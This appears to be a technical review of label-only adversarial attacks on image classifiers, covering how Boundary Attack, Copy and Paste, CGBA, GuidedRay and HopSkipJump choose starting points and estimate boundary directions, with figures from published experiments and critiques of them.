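In the two-pixel example, the distance to the boundary is 0.40 when the attacker raises only the first pixel, 0.30 when raising only the second, and 0.24 when raising both equally. The attacker finds these distances using only labels and can compare them to choose a direction. Small steps gave no such feedback because they left the label unchanged, but a small change in direction usually changes the distance by a small amount.

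The queries that matter in this attack all fall near the boundary, even though it appears to start from the original. It also has its own version of the infinite loss, because Xu and colleagues set $f$ to infinity for any direction that never reaches the "dog" region, such as lowering both pixels. A ray search therefore needs a first direction with an adversarial input somewhere along it, so that the distance is finite. A line search along a random direction can find one, which the attack then tries to improve.

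Some attacks move away from the original image to take measurements and then return to it. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) introduces one called qFool. It adds random noise to the original until the label changes, then searches for a point on the boundary. There it uses random changes to estimate which way the boundary faces. Then it returns to the original and searches outward along the estimated direction. This works to the extent that the boundary faces roughly the same way at the noisy point as near the best adversarial image, so the method relies on the boundary having little curvature.

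### Noise is a convenience

The boundary search can start from any input whose label differs from the original image's, including a photograph of something else. Brendel and colleagues chose uniform noise because it is the maximum-entropy distribution over valid images, so it assumes the least about what the attacker knows. Noise also requires no photographs, and the attacker can generate as much as needed. Checking whether a noise image is adversarial takes one query, the same as for a photograph.

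Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared the two directions directly when testing their recent attack. On ResNet-50, the boundary was far from the original in both, at an average distance of 50 toward uniform noise and 55 toward a random picture from another class. In complete attacks with a budget of 500 queries, starting from the picture did about as well as noise or better. With their own search method, the picture led noise by 76.0% to 72.0% on a vision transformer and trailed by 43.0% to 43.5% on a network trained to resist attacks. With an older search method, it led on both networks, by 14 and 18 percentage points. These rates come from 200 images each, so the smaller gaps mean little. The larger ones suggest that a slightly shorter starting distance helps little if the direction is poor for the search that follows.

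Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that a random direction independent of the model has zero expected agreement with the signs of the true gradient. For a flat boundary, the angle between the line from the original image to the noise start and the shortest path to the boundary has a cosine of $r$ divided by the current distance. With an $r$ of 0.123 and a distance of 49, the angle is 89.9 degrees, so the rest of the attack consists of turning the line through nearly a right angle.

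Noise can also fail as a starting point, because the classifier may give it the same label as the original. With a thousand labels this is unlikely for any particular photograph, but with two it can rule out noise entirely. A face-verification model, for example, labels two pictures either "same person" or "different people". It presumably labels noise "different people", so an attacker can start from noise to dodge recognition but not to pass for somebody else. Drawing new noise may not help, because images of uniform noise are statistically similar, and a model that gives the original label to one will often give it to the next. Some models keep returning the original label for noise even in untargeted attacks, and the attacker then needs to start from a photograph or another kind of image.

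### How far away noise lies

Two distances matter: how far the noise image is from the original, and how far out the boundary is on the line between them.

The first follows from the arithmetic of uniform random numbers. If one colour value in the original is $x_i$, on the scale from 0 to 1, and the noise value is uniform on the same range, the average squared difference is

$$\left(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

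The first term is zero for a mid-grey image, so uniform noise is about $\sqrt{150{,}528/12} = 112$ from it. The distance from a completely black or white image is about $\sqrt{150{,}528/3} = 224$. Real photographs lie in between, and the published run started at a distance of 145.

The boundary is closer than that, because the label changes well before the picture has turned into pure noise. Turning the earlier formula round gives the distance at which a random line meets a flat boundary:

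$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{d}}{z}.$$

Since $z$ is usually of the order of 1, $t$ is usually of the order of $r\sqrt{d}$. On ResNet-50, $r\sqrt{d}$ is about 48, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 49 along Gaussian random directions. The first perturbation the attack finds is therefore about 400 times as long as the smallest one.

The dimension explains most of this gap. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, the Boundary Attack's median score corresponds to an $r$ of 0.13, almost the same as on ImageNet. But $\sqrt{d}$ is only 55, so the estimate for a random direction is about 7, compared with 48 on ImageNet. Larger images therefore need a much larger random change to be misclassified, even though the well-chosen change stays about the same size.

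*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves the $\sqrt{d}$ relation for flat boundaries and extends it to slightly curved ones. It gives the example of a cauliflower photograph that a classifier labels "artichoke" after any of three perturbations. The random noise needed to change the label is plainly visible, while the smallest perturbation that does so is not. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) reaches the same $\sqrt{d}$ scaling for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, and its bounds predicted the behaviour of deep networks well in experiments.

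The match between 48 and 49 is closer than the theory deserves, for several reasons:

- **The value of $r$ is an overestimate.** It comes from the perturbations that the Boundary Attack found, and the true minimum can only be smaller. DeepFool, the gradient-based attack in the same comparison, found smaller ones on ResNet-50, and its score gives an estimate of 41.
- **The images and the trained weights are different.** The score is a median over 250 images from a 2018 paper, while the distance of 49 is an average from a 2026 one.
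- **A single flat boundary would give much more varied distances.** Half of all random rays would point away from it and never meet it. Even if the attacker could go both ways along each line, the median distance would be 71, and one line in twenty would need more than 16 times $r\sqrt{d}$. The 2026 measurements are nothing like this, with a median of 47 next to the average of 49. The likely reason is that a real classifier has many other labels, so a ray that misses one boundary soon meets another.
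- **Noise is not a purely random direction.** Blending a photograph with uniform noise also fades it towards grey. In the run with a starting error of 0.14, about 0.057 of that error comes from lost contrast and the remaining 0.083 from the randomness itself.

The theorem for curved boundaries adds little assurance for a single random direction. Fawzi and colleagues measure a boundary's curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits against it on either side. For the result to hold at least 80% of the time for one random direction in an ImageNet-sized image, their condition requires a radius of about 800 million times $r$. That is about 100 million, in a space whose opposite corners are 388 apart. Such a boundary is practically flat, and even then the guaranteed range runs from 0.3 to 33 times $r\sqrt{d}$.

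Their experiments support a related claim more strongly. The theory predicts that the smallest adversarial change within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, rather than along one random direction, has length $r\sqrt{d/m}$. They tested this in subspaces with 1% of the full number of dimensions, using 1,000 images per network. The measured distance was on average 1.04 times the prediction on two ImageNet networks, and 1.05 and 1.10 times on smaller networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

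This result also helps explain why an attack can recover from such a distant start, since each further direction the attacker explores shortens the distance. One random direction reaches the boundary at a distance of 48. If the attacker could combine 1,500 random directions, about 1% of the total, in the best possible way, the nearest boundary point would be about 1.2 away, or ten times $r$.

### Does the choice of noise affect the result?

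An attack that starts from random noise will take a different path each time. Brendel and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image. Five runs ended with a mean squared error between $4.4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$, and the other five between $9.8 \times 10^{-8}$ and $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$. The perturbations within each group looked alike. They conclude that the attack is "very stable against the choice of the initial point" and describe the two groups as minima with similar distances.

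The squared distances of the two groups differ by a factor of about 2.2, so the actual distances differ by a factor of about 1.5. For a 224 by 224 image they would be roughly 0.08 and 0.12. Both changes are invisible, so the difference would hardly matter to an attacker, but it might matter to someone measuring a model's robustness, because a single run could give a distance 50% larger than the smallest one the attack can find. Repeating the attack reduces this risk. If the two results really are equally likely, at least one of three runs would find the closer one seven times out of eight.

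The starting noise may not have caused the five-to-five split. Each run differed in both its starting image and its later random steps, and the test does not separate their effects. The test also covers only one original image and compares the runs after they had converged, which can take more than a million queries for this attack. The good final results of all ten runs therefore do not show that the starting point is unimportant to an attacker who has to stop early.

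The starting distance probably does matter to an attacker with a limited query budget. The qFool paper by Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard argues that a starting point closer to the original generally leads to a smaller final perturbation, and gives this as a reason to update the starting point repeatedly within a limited budget. In untargeted ImageNet tests by Chen and colleagues, which began from noise blends, the Boundary Attack's median distance was still 36.9 after 1,000 queries and 32.0 after 5,000, and it reached 2.7 only after 20,000. At 1,000 queries, most of the distance in the median image was left over from the starting noise. The run that Brendel and colleagues published was much faster than the typical run in this later test, reaching a distance of about 4 after 4,513 queries.

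## Starting points when the wrong label is chosen in advance

Random noise rarely works as a starting point for a targeted attack, which needs one particular wrong label. An ImageNet classifier has 999 wrong labels. If noise images were spread evenly over them, an attacker would need about a thousand draws to hit the right one. But images of uniform noise are so alike that the spread is probably far from even, so extra draws would hardly help for most targets. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard call it almost impossible to reach a specific label by adding random noise to the original image. For a 2018 competition on images with 200 possible labels, Brunner and colleagues built an attack that only guesses at random. They used it only for untargeted attacks, where any of 199 labels would do, because their first experiments suggested that targeted attacks were too hard for it.

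Researchers study targeted attacks despite the difficulty because ImageNet has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack can succeed merely by changing the label from Egyptian cat to Persian cat. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three ways to choose the target. The average case takes a wrong label at random, the best case reports whichever wrong label was easiest to reach, and the worst case reports the hardest. Brunner and colleagues and the later studies of targeted starts use random targets, so their figures describe the average case.

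Outside a benchmark, an attacker can choose a broader target than a single label. Brunner and colleagues tried to make Google Cloud Vision label a photograph of a person as a bear. They accepted any top label containing the word "bear", such as "grizzly bear" or "brown bear", but also required that words like "face" and "person" appear nowhere in the output. The attack succeeded after 346 queries, though the change to the image was still visible.

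### Starting from a picture of the target class

A targeted attack usually starts from a picture of the target class, such as the Dalmatian photograph that Brendel and colleagues used. Many later attacks begin by searching for the decision boundary between such a picture and the original image.

An image of the target class is a reliable starting point, but it is far from the original. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023), in *CGBA*, took a random ImageNet picture of the target class and searched for the boundary on the line to the original. The search used about 20 queries and ended at a distance of about 85, compared with an average of 55 in the untargeted tests by Liu, Zhang and colleagues. A targeted attack has to go further along such a line because it must reach the target label, and it may pass through several other labels on the way.

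The rest of the attack is also slower. Reza and colleagues ran untargeted and targeted versions of HopSkipJumpAttack against ResNet-50. The median distance was 13.4 for untargeted attacks and 64.3 for targeted ones after 1,000 queries, and 1.8 and 8.0 after 20,000. To see why, they plotted slices of the boundary around five untargeted and five targeted starting points. The untargeted boundaries were nearly flat, while the targeted ones curved sharply around a narrow adversarial region.

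The untargeted version of qFool, by Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, relies on a nearly flat boundary, so the targeted version stays near the target region instead of returning to the original image. It takes a small step from the boundary into the target region, runs another boundary search from there to the original, and repeats.

Brunner and colleagues improved the usual start by searching the ImageNet validation set for pictures of the target class and taking the one closest to the original image. Comparing distances runs on the attacker's own computer and uses no queries, and the boundary search that followed usually took fewer than 10. The original Boundary Attack did better in their tests than in earlier studies, and they suggest this start as one possible reason. In 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues observed that most existing attacks were still designed around the search, with little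 attention to the starting point.

### Pasting in a piece of another picture

Brunner, Diehl and Knoll, who also co-wrote *Guessing Smart*, studied the choice of starting point in *Copy and Paste*. They proposed that a good start should be close to the original, so that the attack has less distance to remove, and should differ from it in only a few regions, so that the attack has fewer values to search. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, and if most of them already match the original, the attack can leave those alone.

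A small patch does well on both criteria, while a full photograph of the target class does badly because it replaces the whole picture. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, so a patch that covers 4% of the picture gives a fifth of the full photograph's distance if the typical difference per value is the same.

The three researchers make their starting image as follows:

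1. Take several pictures of the target class from the ImageNet validation set.
2. Use a surrogate model to compute a saliency map for each picture, which marks the pixels that matter most to its label. For a picture of a lion, these would mostly be on the face.
3. Smooth and amplify the map, so that it covers one or more connected patches instead of scattered pixels.
4. Scale and move each patch at random and blend it into the original. Repeat until there are 50 candidates.
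5. Rank the candidates by their distance to the original, then send them to the target model in that order. The first that gets the target label becomes the start.

The ranking uses no queries. The attack tries the closest candidates first, so it stops at the closest one that works. It found a starting point for every image in the test, usually within the first 10 candidates. If all 50 candidates failed, the attacker could enlarge the patches or fall back on full pictures.

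The test used 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target label, against an Inception-v3 network. It used the faster version of the Boundary Attack from *Guessing Smart*, which draws its random steps from a more promising distribution. As in that paper, an attack counted as successful when the $\ell_2$ distance from the original image fell below 25.89. The query counts include the queries used to find a starting point.

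| Start | Success within 500 queries | 1,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest picture of the target class | 4% | 9% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Pasted patch | 29% | 38% | 75% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patch, attack settings tuned | 32% | 49% | 86% | 96% | 1,028 |

The patch alone cut the median number of queries by 72%. The paper's headline figure of 81% also includes tuning, and the researchers did not test the tuned settings with the closest picture as the starting point, so part of that gain may not come from the choice of start. The patch helped most at small query budgets, raising success about sevenfold at 500 queries but only from 80% to 90% at 15,000.

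The saliency maps come from a surrogate model, and another model may rely on different pixels, so the maps bring in some of the uncertainty of a transfer attack. Brunner, Diehl and Knoll smoothed the maps for this reason and expected the patches to work on other models too. Their experiment tests this only weakly, because the surrogate, an Inception-ResNet network, is related to the Inception-v3 network they attacked. An attacker could also cut out the object in other ways, such as by hand.

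### When the starting image already counts as a success

Some of the pasted images were within the distance limit before the attack had refined them. One, a picture with a garter snake pasted into it, took a single query. The benchmark counted it as an adversarial example, although the snake was plainly visible and "garter snake" is a reasonable label for the picture.

The distance limit allows this because it takes no account of how the change is spread. A change of that size may be hard to notice when it is spread thinly over the whole image, but it can also be concentrated in one spot. If the values inside a patch differ from the original by 0.3, or about 77 steps out of 255, the patch can be almost 50 by 50 pixels and still be within the limit. It would cover about 3% of the picture and be larger than a whole CIFAR-10 image, which is enough to show a recognisable object.

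Brunner, Diehl and Knoll raise this objection to their own result, writing that an image visibly containing both a car and a dog "should not be considered adversarial". They take the result as a sign that benchmarks of this kind are reaching their limits. They would replace $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances with measures based on human perception. For high-resolution images, they would also score the top few labels instead of only the top one, or use a model that detects several objects.

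The objection counts more against the reported success rates than against the method. *Copy and Paste* does not report how many starts were already below the limit, so it is unclear how much of the 29% success rate at 500 queries comes from pictures with a visible object in them. The attack can keep reducing the change once it is below the limit, though, and in the published examples the change was almost invisible after fewer than 1,000 queries. A fairer comparison would give the median distance for both starts after a fixed number of queries, or use a much lower limit. The paper shows the two starts side by side for only one image.

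### Choosing among several target pictures

The closest picture does not always have the closest boundary. Two pictures can be equally far from the original while the label changes early on the line to one and late on the line to the other. Reza and colleagues therefore choose by the distance to the boundary, which takes queries to measure. Their method uses $K$ random pictures of the target class:

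1. Run a boundary search between the original and one of the pictures, and record the distance.
2. For each other picture, send one query, for the point that lies at the recorded distance from the original in the direction of that picture.
3. If the classifier returns the target label there, run a boundary search to find the closer crossing, and record the new distance. Otherwise go on to the next picture.

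The single query in step 2 keeps the cost low. Fifty full boundary searches at 20 queries each would take 1,000 queries. With the check, the attack searches only when a picture is likely to improve the record. If the pictures come in random order, the chance that the $k$-th beats all those before it is $1/k$, so the expected number of improvements after the opening picture is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{50} \approx 3.5.$$

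Using fifty pictures should therefore add 49 single queries and three or four searches, or about 120 queries in total. Reza and colleagues measured an increase of around 110.

Using about 130 queries to choose a starting picture cut the starting distance from about 85 to below 55. When Reza and colleagues' targeted attack, CGBA-H, began from one random picture on ResNet-50, it had a similar median distance, 56, after 1,000 queries. The advantage of choosing the start lasted into the later stages on ResNet-50, and the supplement to *CGBA* reports faster convergence on three more ImageNet networks, including a vision transformer. Reza and colleagues expect the same selection to help other attacks, since it does not depend on the search that follows. They did not compare it with starting from the closest picture or from a pasted patch.

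Trying several starts may also improve the final result, because label-only attacks can converge to different images depending on where they begin. *BOSH* (2019) reports running Sign-OPT, a label-only attack that adjusts a direction away from the original image, from about 400 random starting points on a network for handwritten digits. The final distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55. This 14% gap is modest, but further searching from the worse start would not have closed it, because the attack had already converged. Choosing the start with the shortest initial distance reduces this problem but does not remove it, because that start may not lead to the best final image.

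### GuidedRay and the search for a direction

*GuidedRay*, which Yuan, Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a picture of the target class to choose the direction of the change. The attack works under an $\ell_\infty$ limit and considers only sign directions, in which every colour value moves up or down by the same amount $r$. Attacks with full access to a model often end up with changes of this form. Each value moves up if the target picture is brighter there than the original, and down if it is darker.

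Taking only the signs discards the size of each difference, so the resulting ray usually misses the target picture and may never enter the target class. In the two-pixel example, (0.2, 0.95) is a dog. To move toward it from the cat at (0.4, 0.4), the first pixel must decrease and the second must increase. Changing both at the same rate until they reach their limits leads to (0, 1), where $S$ is exactly zero, and the label never becomes "dog" along the way.

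Yuan, Shen and colleagues measured how often a sign direction built from another picture leads to the target label. For each of three data sets, they took 5,000 correctly classified images with random target labels and tested 200 distances along each direction. The table gives the share of directions that reached the target label at one or more of those distances.

| Data set | Number of labels | Direction from a picture of another class | Direction from a picture of the target class |
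|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.5% | 10.1% |

Taking the direction from a target picture less than doubled the chance of reaching the chosen label on CIFAR-10 but raised it about 19-fold on ImageNet, where an uninformed direction can lead to far more wrong labels. Still, nine out of ten directions from target pictures failed on ImageNet, so an attacker has to try many.

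Trying many directions works better when they differ from one another. On CIFAR-10, the researchers made sets of 200 directions by altering target images and sorted them by how many signs had changed from the original direction. In every group, between 38% and 40% of individual directions succeeded, but the chance that a set contained at least one success rose from 73% for the most similar directions to 98% for the most varied. Similar directions tend to succeed or fail together, so adding more of them helps little.

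GuidedRay varies its target pictures at random. It adds noise to a picture, rotates it, crops and enlarges it, or changes its colours, and then takes the signs to get a direction. It tests the direction with one query, at the same $\ell_2$ distance from the original as the altered picture. If the classifier returns the target label, the attack runs a boundary search along the direction and hands it to RayS, an existing search that improves a direction by flipping blocks of signs. If not, it drops the direction, even though the ray might reach the target at some other distance.

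Yuan, Shen and colleagues report inconsistent figures for this test. One query accepted 47.2% of directions from unaltered ImageNet target images, but a scan of 200 distances found only 10.1%, and a test at one distance should not accept far more directions than the scan. The 47.2% also conflicts with the full procedure, which found a starting direction for only 42.0% of ImageNet images with up to 10,000 queries. The 10.1% figure fits the other results better.

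### How much GuidedRay's start helps

The main comparison tested GuidedRay against five other label-only attacks on 1,000 images per data set. RayS used its usual start, in which every sign is positive. The other four, including HopSkipJumpAttack, began from the same single target picture that GuidedRay received. The table shows the success rates of GuidedRay and of the best of the five other attacks at each budget.

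| Data set and $\ell_\infty$ limit | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | GuidedRay, 1 picture | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| | GuidedRay, 10 pictures | 15.3% | 36.2% | 78.4% | 91.1% |
| | Best other attack | 5.2% | 14.1% | 41.5% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.03 | GuidedRay, 1 picture | 2.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% | 30.4% |
| | GuidedRay, 50 pictures | 5.4% | 13.3% | 34.2% | 49.1% |
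| | Best other attack | 0.5% | 1.8% | 11.5% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | GuidedRay, 1 picture | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| | GuidedRay, 30 pictures | 36.2% | 50.9% | 71.3% | 77.4% |
| | Best other attack | 15.0% | 18.3% | 27.1% | 35.5% |

When each attack had one picture, GuidedRay led at every budget. RayS with its usual start never succeeded on ImageNet, and in a separate test it found no starting direction for any image within 10,000 queries. The rows with more pictures show how much GuidedRay gains from them, but they are not a fair comparison because the other attacks had only one. Those attacks would probably also improve if they could choose among 30 pictures, as CGBA does. Yuan, Shen and colleagues tested neither CGBA nor *Copy and Paste*.

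The ImageNet limit is also very loose. It allows every colour value to change by 0.2, or 51 steps out of 255, which is plainly visible and four times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues used. At that limit, success depends almost entirely on finding a starting direction. GuidedRay found a start for 42.0% of the images within 10,000 queries and succeeded on 40.2% within 5,000, so nearly every attack that found a start also succeeded. Attacks that begin at the target picture always have a valid start, and GuidedRay gives up that guarantee to use directions that suit its search.

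Two further tests separate the effect of the starting point from that of the search method. On CIFAR-100, giving RayS one direction from a target picture helped only modestly, and most of GuidedRay's advantage came from generating and testing many directions. Replacing RayS with a cruder search that flips random blocks of signs lowered success on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 queries from 81.0% to 69.5%, still well above the 38.9% for RayS from its usual start.

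GuidedRay also outperformed four other attacks on two CIFAR-10 models trained to resist adversarial examples, but it succeeded on only 5.7% of images after 5,000 queries, compared with 1.3% for the next best attack. A better starting point helps little against these models because their decision boundaries are further from the images.

The advantage nearly disappears when any wrong label will do. Yuan, Shen and colleagues built an untargeted attack that takes its directions from noisy copies of the original image, and compared it with RayS from its usual start. On CIFAR-10, their attack had a success rate of 28.5% after 1,000 queries, compared with 23.0% for RayS. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 0.03, both attacks reached 67.6% after 1,000 queries and stayed within about a percentage point at the other query budgets.

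## How later boundary attacks use fewer queries

The Boundary Attack picks its directions at random, and a failed query gives it almost no information. Most later label-only attacks also start from an input that meets the attacker's goal, according to *GuidedRay*, but they use their queries more efficiently. Some draw random steps from a more promising distribution, some measure which way the decision boundary faces, and some use geometry to get as close as possible to the original image along each direction they try. Maho and colleagues estimate that attacking one ImageNet image takes around a million queries with the Boundary Attack, tens of thousands with the attacks that followed it, and a few thousand with GeoDA, a method from 2020.

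### Better random steps

Brunner and colleagues kept the Boundary Attack's random walk but changed how it samples noise. The Boundary Attack draws noise separately for every colour value, which looks like television static. Their attack uses Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics in which neighbouring pixels change together. It also uses a regional mask to concentrate the noise on parts of the image that still differ from the original, and biases the noise towards the gradient of a surrogate model. According to Reza and colleagues, the smooth noise helped most.

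Chen and colleagues object that the surrogate gradient, like a transfer attack, helps only if the surrogate and target models have similar boundaries. A poor surrogate does limited damage, though, because the attack still uses the target's own label to decide whether each step counts. The biased attack won second place in the targeted part of a 2018 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The *Copy and Paste* results in the previous section also come from this attack.

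Dong and colleagues based their attack on an evolution strategy, a search method that adds random noise to the current solution and keeps the result if it is better. They prove that plain noise almost never works in high dimensions. Let $D$ be the distance from the current adversarial image to the original, $d$ the number of colour values and $\sigma$ the spread of the noise in each value. If the spread is the same everywhere and the noise has an average of zero, their theorem reduces to

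$$P(\text{closer to the original}) \le \frac{4D^2}{\sigma^2 d^2}.$$

Their face images have 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values, and they set $\sigma$ to 0.01 times the distance $D$ to the original. The chance that a draw lands closer is then at most about 1 in 35,000, and the true chance is far smaller because the proof uses a very general inequality. The noise has a length of about $1.94D$ and is nearly perpendicular to the line to the original, so a typical draw lands more than twice as far away. To land closer, the noise would need a component towards the original of 188 standard deviations. Much shorter steps would land closer about half the time, but would reduce the distance by only something like one part in 100,000.

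Dong and colleagues pull every step towards the original image by adding $\mu(x - x')$, where $x$ is the original and $x'$ the current image. The Boundary Attack already had a pull of this kind. After each batch of trials they multiply $\mu$ by $\exp(P - 1/5)$, where $P$ is the share of recent steps that succeeded. The pull gets stronger when more than a fifth succeed and weaker when fewer do.

Their attack also keeps a separate variance for every value it searches and raises the variance of values that changed a lot in successful steps. It changes only a twentieth of the values in each step and is more likely to choose those with a high variance. It draws the noise on a grid of 45 by 45 pixels and enlarges it to full size, which again makes the noise smooth.

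An experiment on SphereFace, a face-recognition model, shows how much each part contributed. The attacker changed one of two photographs of the same person until the model no longer matched them. The figures are mean squared errors after 10,000 queries, averaged over 500 pairs.

| Attack | Average error |
|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.00070 |
| Evolution strategy with the inward pull only | 0.00026 |
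| The same with learned variances | 0.00024 |
| The same with a learned choice of values | 0.00017 |
| Full attack, with the smaller grid | 0.000034 |

Learning the variances barely helped by itself, and the smaller grid brought the largest improvement. But a grid of 15 by 15 pixels was too small for the attack to make the fine adjustments it needed, so the changes to the image stayed relatively large.

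On 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 network, the untargeted attack reached an average error of 0.00063 after 5,000 queries, compared with 0.021 for the Boundary Attack. These errors correspond to typical changes of about 6 and 37 steps out of 255 per value. After 100,000 queries the errors were 0.0000074 and 0.000032, so the gap in Euclidean distance had shrunk from about sixfold to twofold. Dong and colleagues report averages but no medians.

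They also tested whether the starting picture matters in impersonation attacks. They had started from the photograph the system compares against, which a real attacker might not have. Starting from another picture of the same person gave nearly identical errors after 100,000 queries, 0.000011 against 0.000012 on SphereFace. This is weak evidence about smaller budgets, where the attack has fewer queries to make up for a poor start.

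Two later attacks extend the idea of learning from past steps. Reza and colleagues describe AHA as centring its random draws on the average of its earlier queries. In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*, Duwe (2026) notes that Dong and colleagues' strategy compares only two candidates at a time, and investigates fuller versions of the same algorithm.

### HopSkipJump and the direction of the boundary

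A rejected step also carries information. If a small move takes the image out of the adversarial region, the opposite move probably leads further in. HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, sends many slightly altered copies of one boundary image and combines all the answers, good and bad, into an estimate of the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It works as follows:

1. Find an input in the adversarial region. For untargeted attacks this is the original blended with random noise, and for targeted attacks it is a picture of the target class. (One passage of the paper swaps the two, but the description of the experiments has them the right way round.)
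2. Run a boundary search between this input and the original, and stop just inside the adversarial region at a point $x_t$.
3. Send $B_t = 100\sqrt{t}$ copies of $x_t$, each with a tiny random change, and estimate the normal from the labels.
4. Step from $x_t$ into the adversarial region along the estimated normal. The first step tried has length $D_t/\sqrt{t}$, where $D_t$ is the distance from $x_t$ to the original. If the new point has the wrong label for the attacker, halve the step and try again.
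5. Return to step 2 with the new point, and finish with a last boundary search when the budget runs out.

Write $\phi$ for the answer to a query, +1 if the input is in the adversarial region and −1 if not. With random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$ of length 1 and a small number $\delta$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b.$$

The attacker keeps each direction if the copy shifted along it stays adversarial, and reverses it if not. For example, the two-pixel classifier from the earlier sections returns "dog" where $3x_1 + 4x_2$ is above 4. Suppose a boundary search has reached (0.8, 0.4), at a distance of 0.40 from the cat at (0.4, 0.4), and the attacker tries four directions.

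| Direction | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | dog | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | dog | (0, 1) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | dog | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | cat | (0.8, 0.6) |

The contributions add up to (1.2, 2.4), which points 10 degrees away from the true normal, (3, 4). In the first round, a step of length 0.40 leads to (0.979, 0.758), which is a dog. The boundary search from there ends at (0.619, 0.536), at a distance of 0.258. The smallest possible distance for a dog is 0.24.

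To keep the answers informative, both the random change and the error in the boundary search must be very small. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate points in the right direction on average only if $\delta$ is very small, and that the error can grow with $(\delta d)^2$. They therefore set $\delta$ to the distance from the original to the latest adversarial point, divided by $d$. For an ImageNet image whose latest adversarial point is 50 away, the random change is only 0.0003 long. For the boundary search, the setting given earlier, $d^{-3/2}$ of the line, guarantees that at least about one copy in six has the other label if the boundary is flat.

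The answers can still be lopsided, so HopSkipJump subtracts their average before combining them. If 80 of 100 copies are adversarial, the average answer is 0.6. Each adversarial copy then has a weight of 0.4 and each of the others −1.6, so the rarer, more informative answers count for more.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the method converges to a point that no small move along the boundary can improve to first order. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the exact gradient and uses step lengths that shrink slightly faster than the $1/\sqrt{t}$ used in practice, so it supports the design but does not cover the attack as people run it.

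#### A poor estimate is good enough

For a flat boundary, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi d}}.$$

With 100 queries on a 224 by 224 colour image, the estimated direction is at an angle of 88.8 degrees to the true one (a cosine of 0.02). This is still much better than the line to a noise image, which makes an angle of about 89.9 degrees with the shortest path to the boundary. Using the earlier figures for ResNet-50, a line at 88.8 degrees would meet a flat boundary at a distance of about 6, compared with 49 for the noise. Real boundaries are curved, so progress is slower than it would be with a flat one.

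The cosine grows with the square root of $B$, so doubling it takes four times as many queries. HopSkipJump uses larger batches each round because its estimates have to be more accurate as the adversarial image gets closer to the unmodified one. It completes about five rounds in its first 1,000 queries and about forty in 20,000.

Targeted attacks were much slower than the untargeted ones reported earlier. On 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 network, their median distance was 72.0 after 1,000 queries and 10.95 after 20,000. After 20,000 queries, the untargeted attack had reached 0.84 and the targeted Boundary Attack 40.9. Chen and colleagues attribute the slow targeted results partly to the starting point, an arbitrary picture of the target class, from which the search may get stuck in a poor local minimum.

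HopSkipJump could also compete with gradient-based attacks. Its $\ell_\infty$ version moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the estimated gradient. On an MNIST model trained to resist attacks, this version succeeded on 11.0% of images after 50,000 queries, with no pixel value changed by more than 0.3. BIM, which uses the model's actual gradient and repeats small steps based on its sign, succeeded on 7.4%.

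#### The same idea in watermarking

Watermarking researchers worked out most of this before anyone used it to attack neural networks. They used "oracle attacks" to remove digital watermarks, which are marks hidden in images, or to learn the secret key behind them.

According to Maho and colleagues, earlier watermarking attacks already estimated the gradient at a "sensitive" point on the boundary and searched in fewer dimensions. They call HopSkipJump "very similar" to the older Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack. Their own attack, SurFree, also borrows from watermarking.

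### Fewer dimensions and flat boundaries

QEBA keeps HopSkipJump's procedure but draws the random changes from a smaller space. This space can be made of small images enlarged to full size, low-frequency patterns, or a set of "intrinsic" components. The smaller space can help because, by the formula for the cosine, using $m$ dimensions instead of $d$ makes the estimate more accurate by a factor of $\sqrt{d/m}$. However, the estimate can only include the part of the normal that lies inside the smaller space.

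For a randomly chosen space, the gain from estimating the normal in fewer dimensions and the loss from missing the part outside the space cancel on average. A low-frequency space helps because it contains more of the normal than a random space of the same size. Networks respond strongly to smooth patterns, so a few thousand smooth directions can capture much of the normal.

Reza and colleagues measured the effect with their attack, CGBA, which also estimates a normal. They used 100 ImageNet images and low-frequency spaces of different sizes. The table gives the median distance of untargeted attacks.

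| Dimensions searched | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84,672 | 10.49 | 4.09 | 2.07 | 1.19 |
| 37,632 | 7.02 | 3.06 | 1.59 | 0.96 |
| 9,408 | 5.29 | 2.42 | 1.49 | 0.88 |
| 2,352 | 4.72 | 2.35 | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| about 1,000 | 4.81 | 2.39 | 1.65 | 1.41 |

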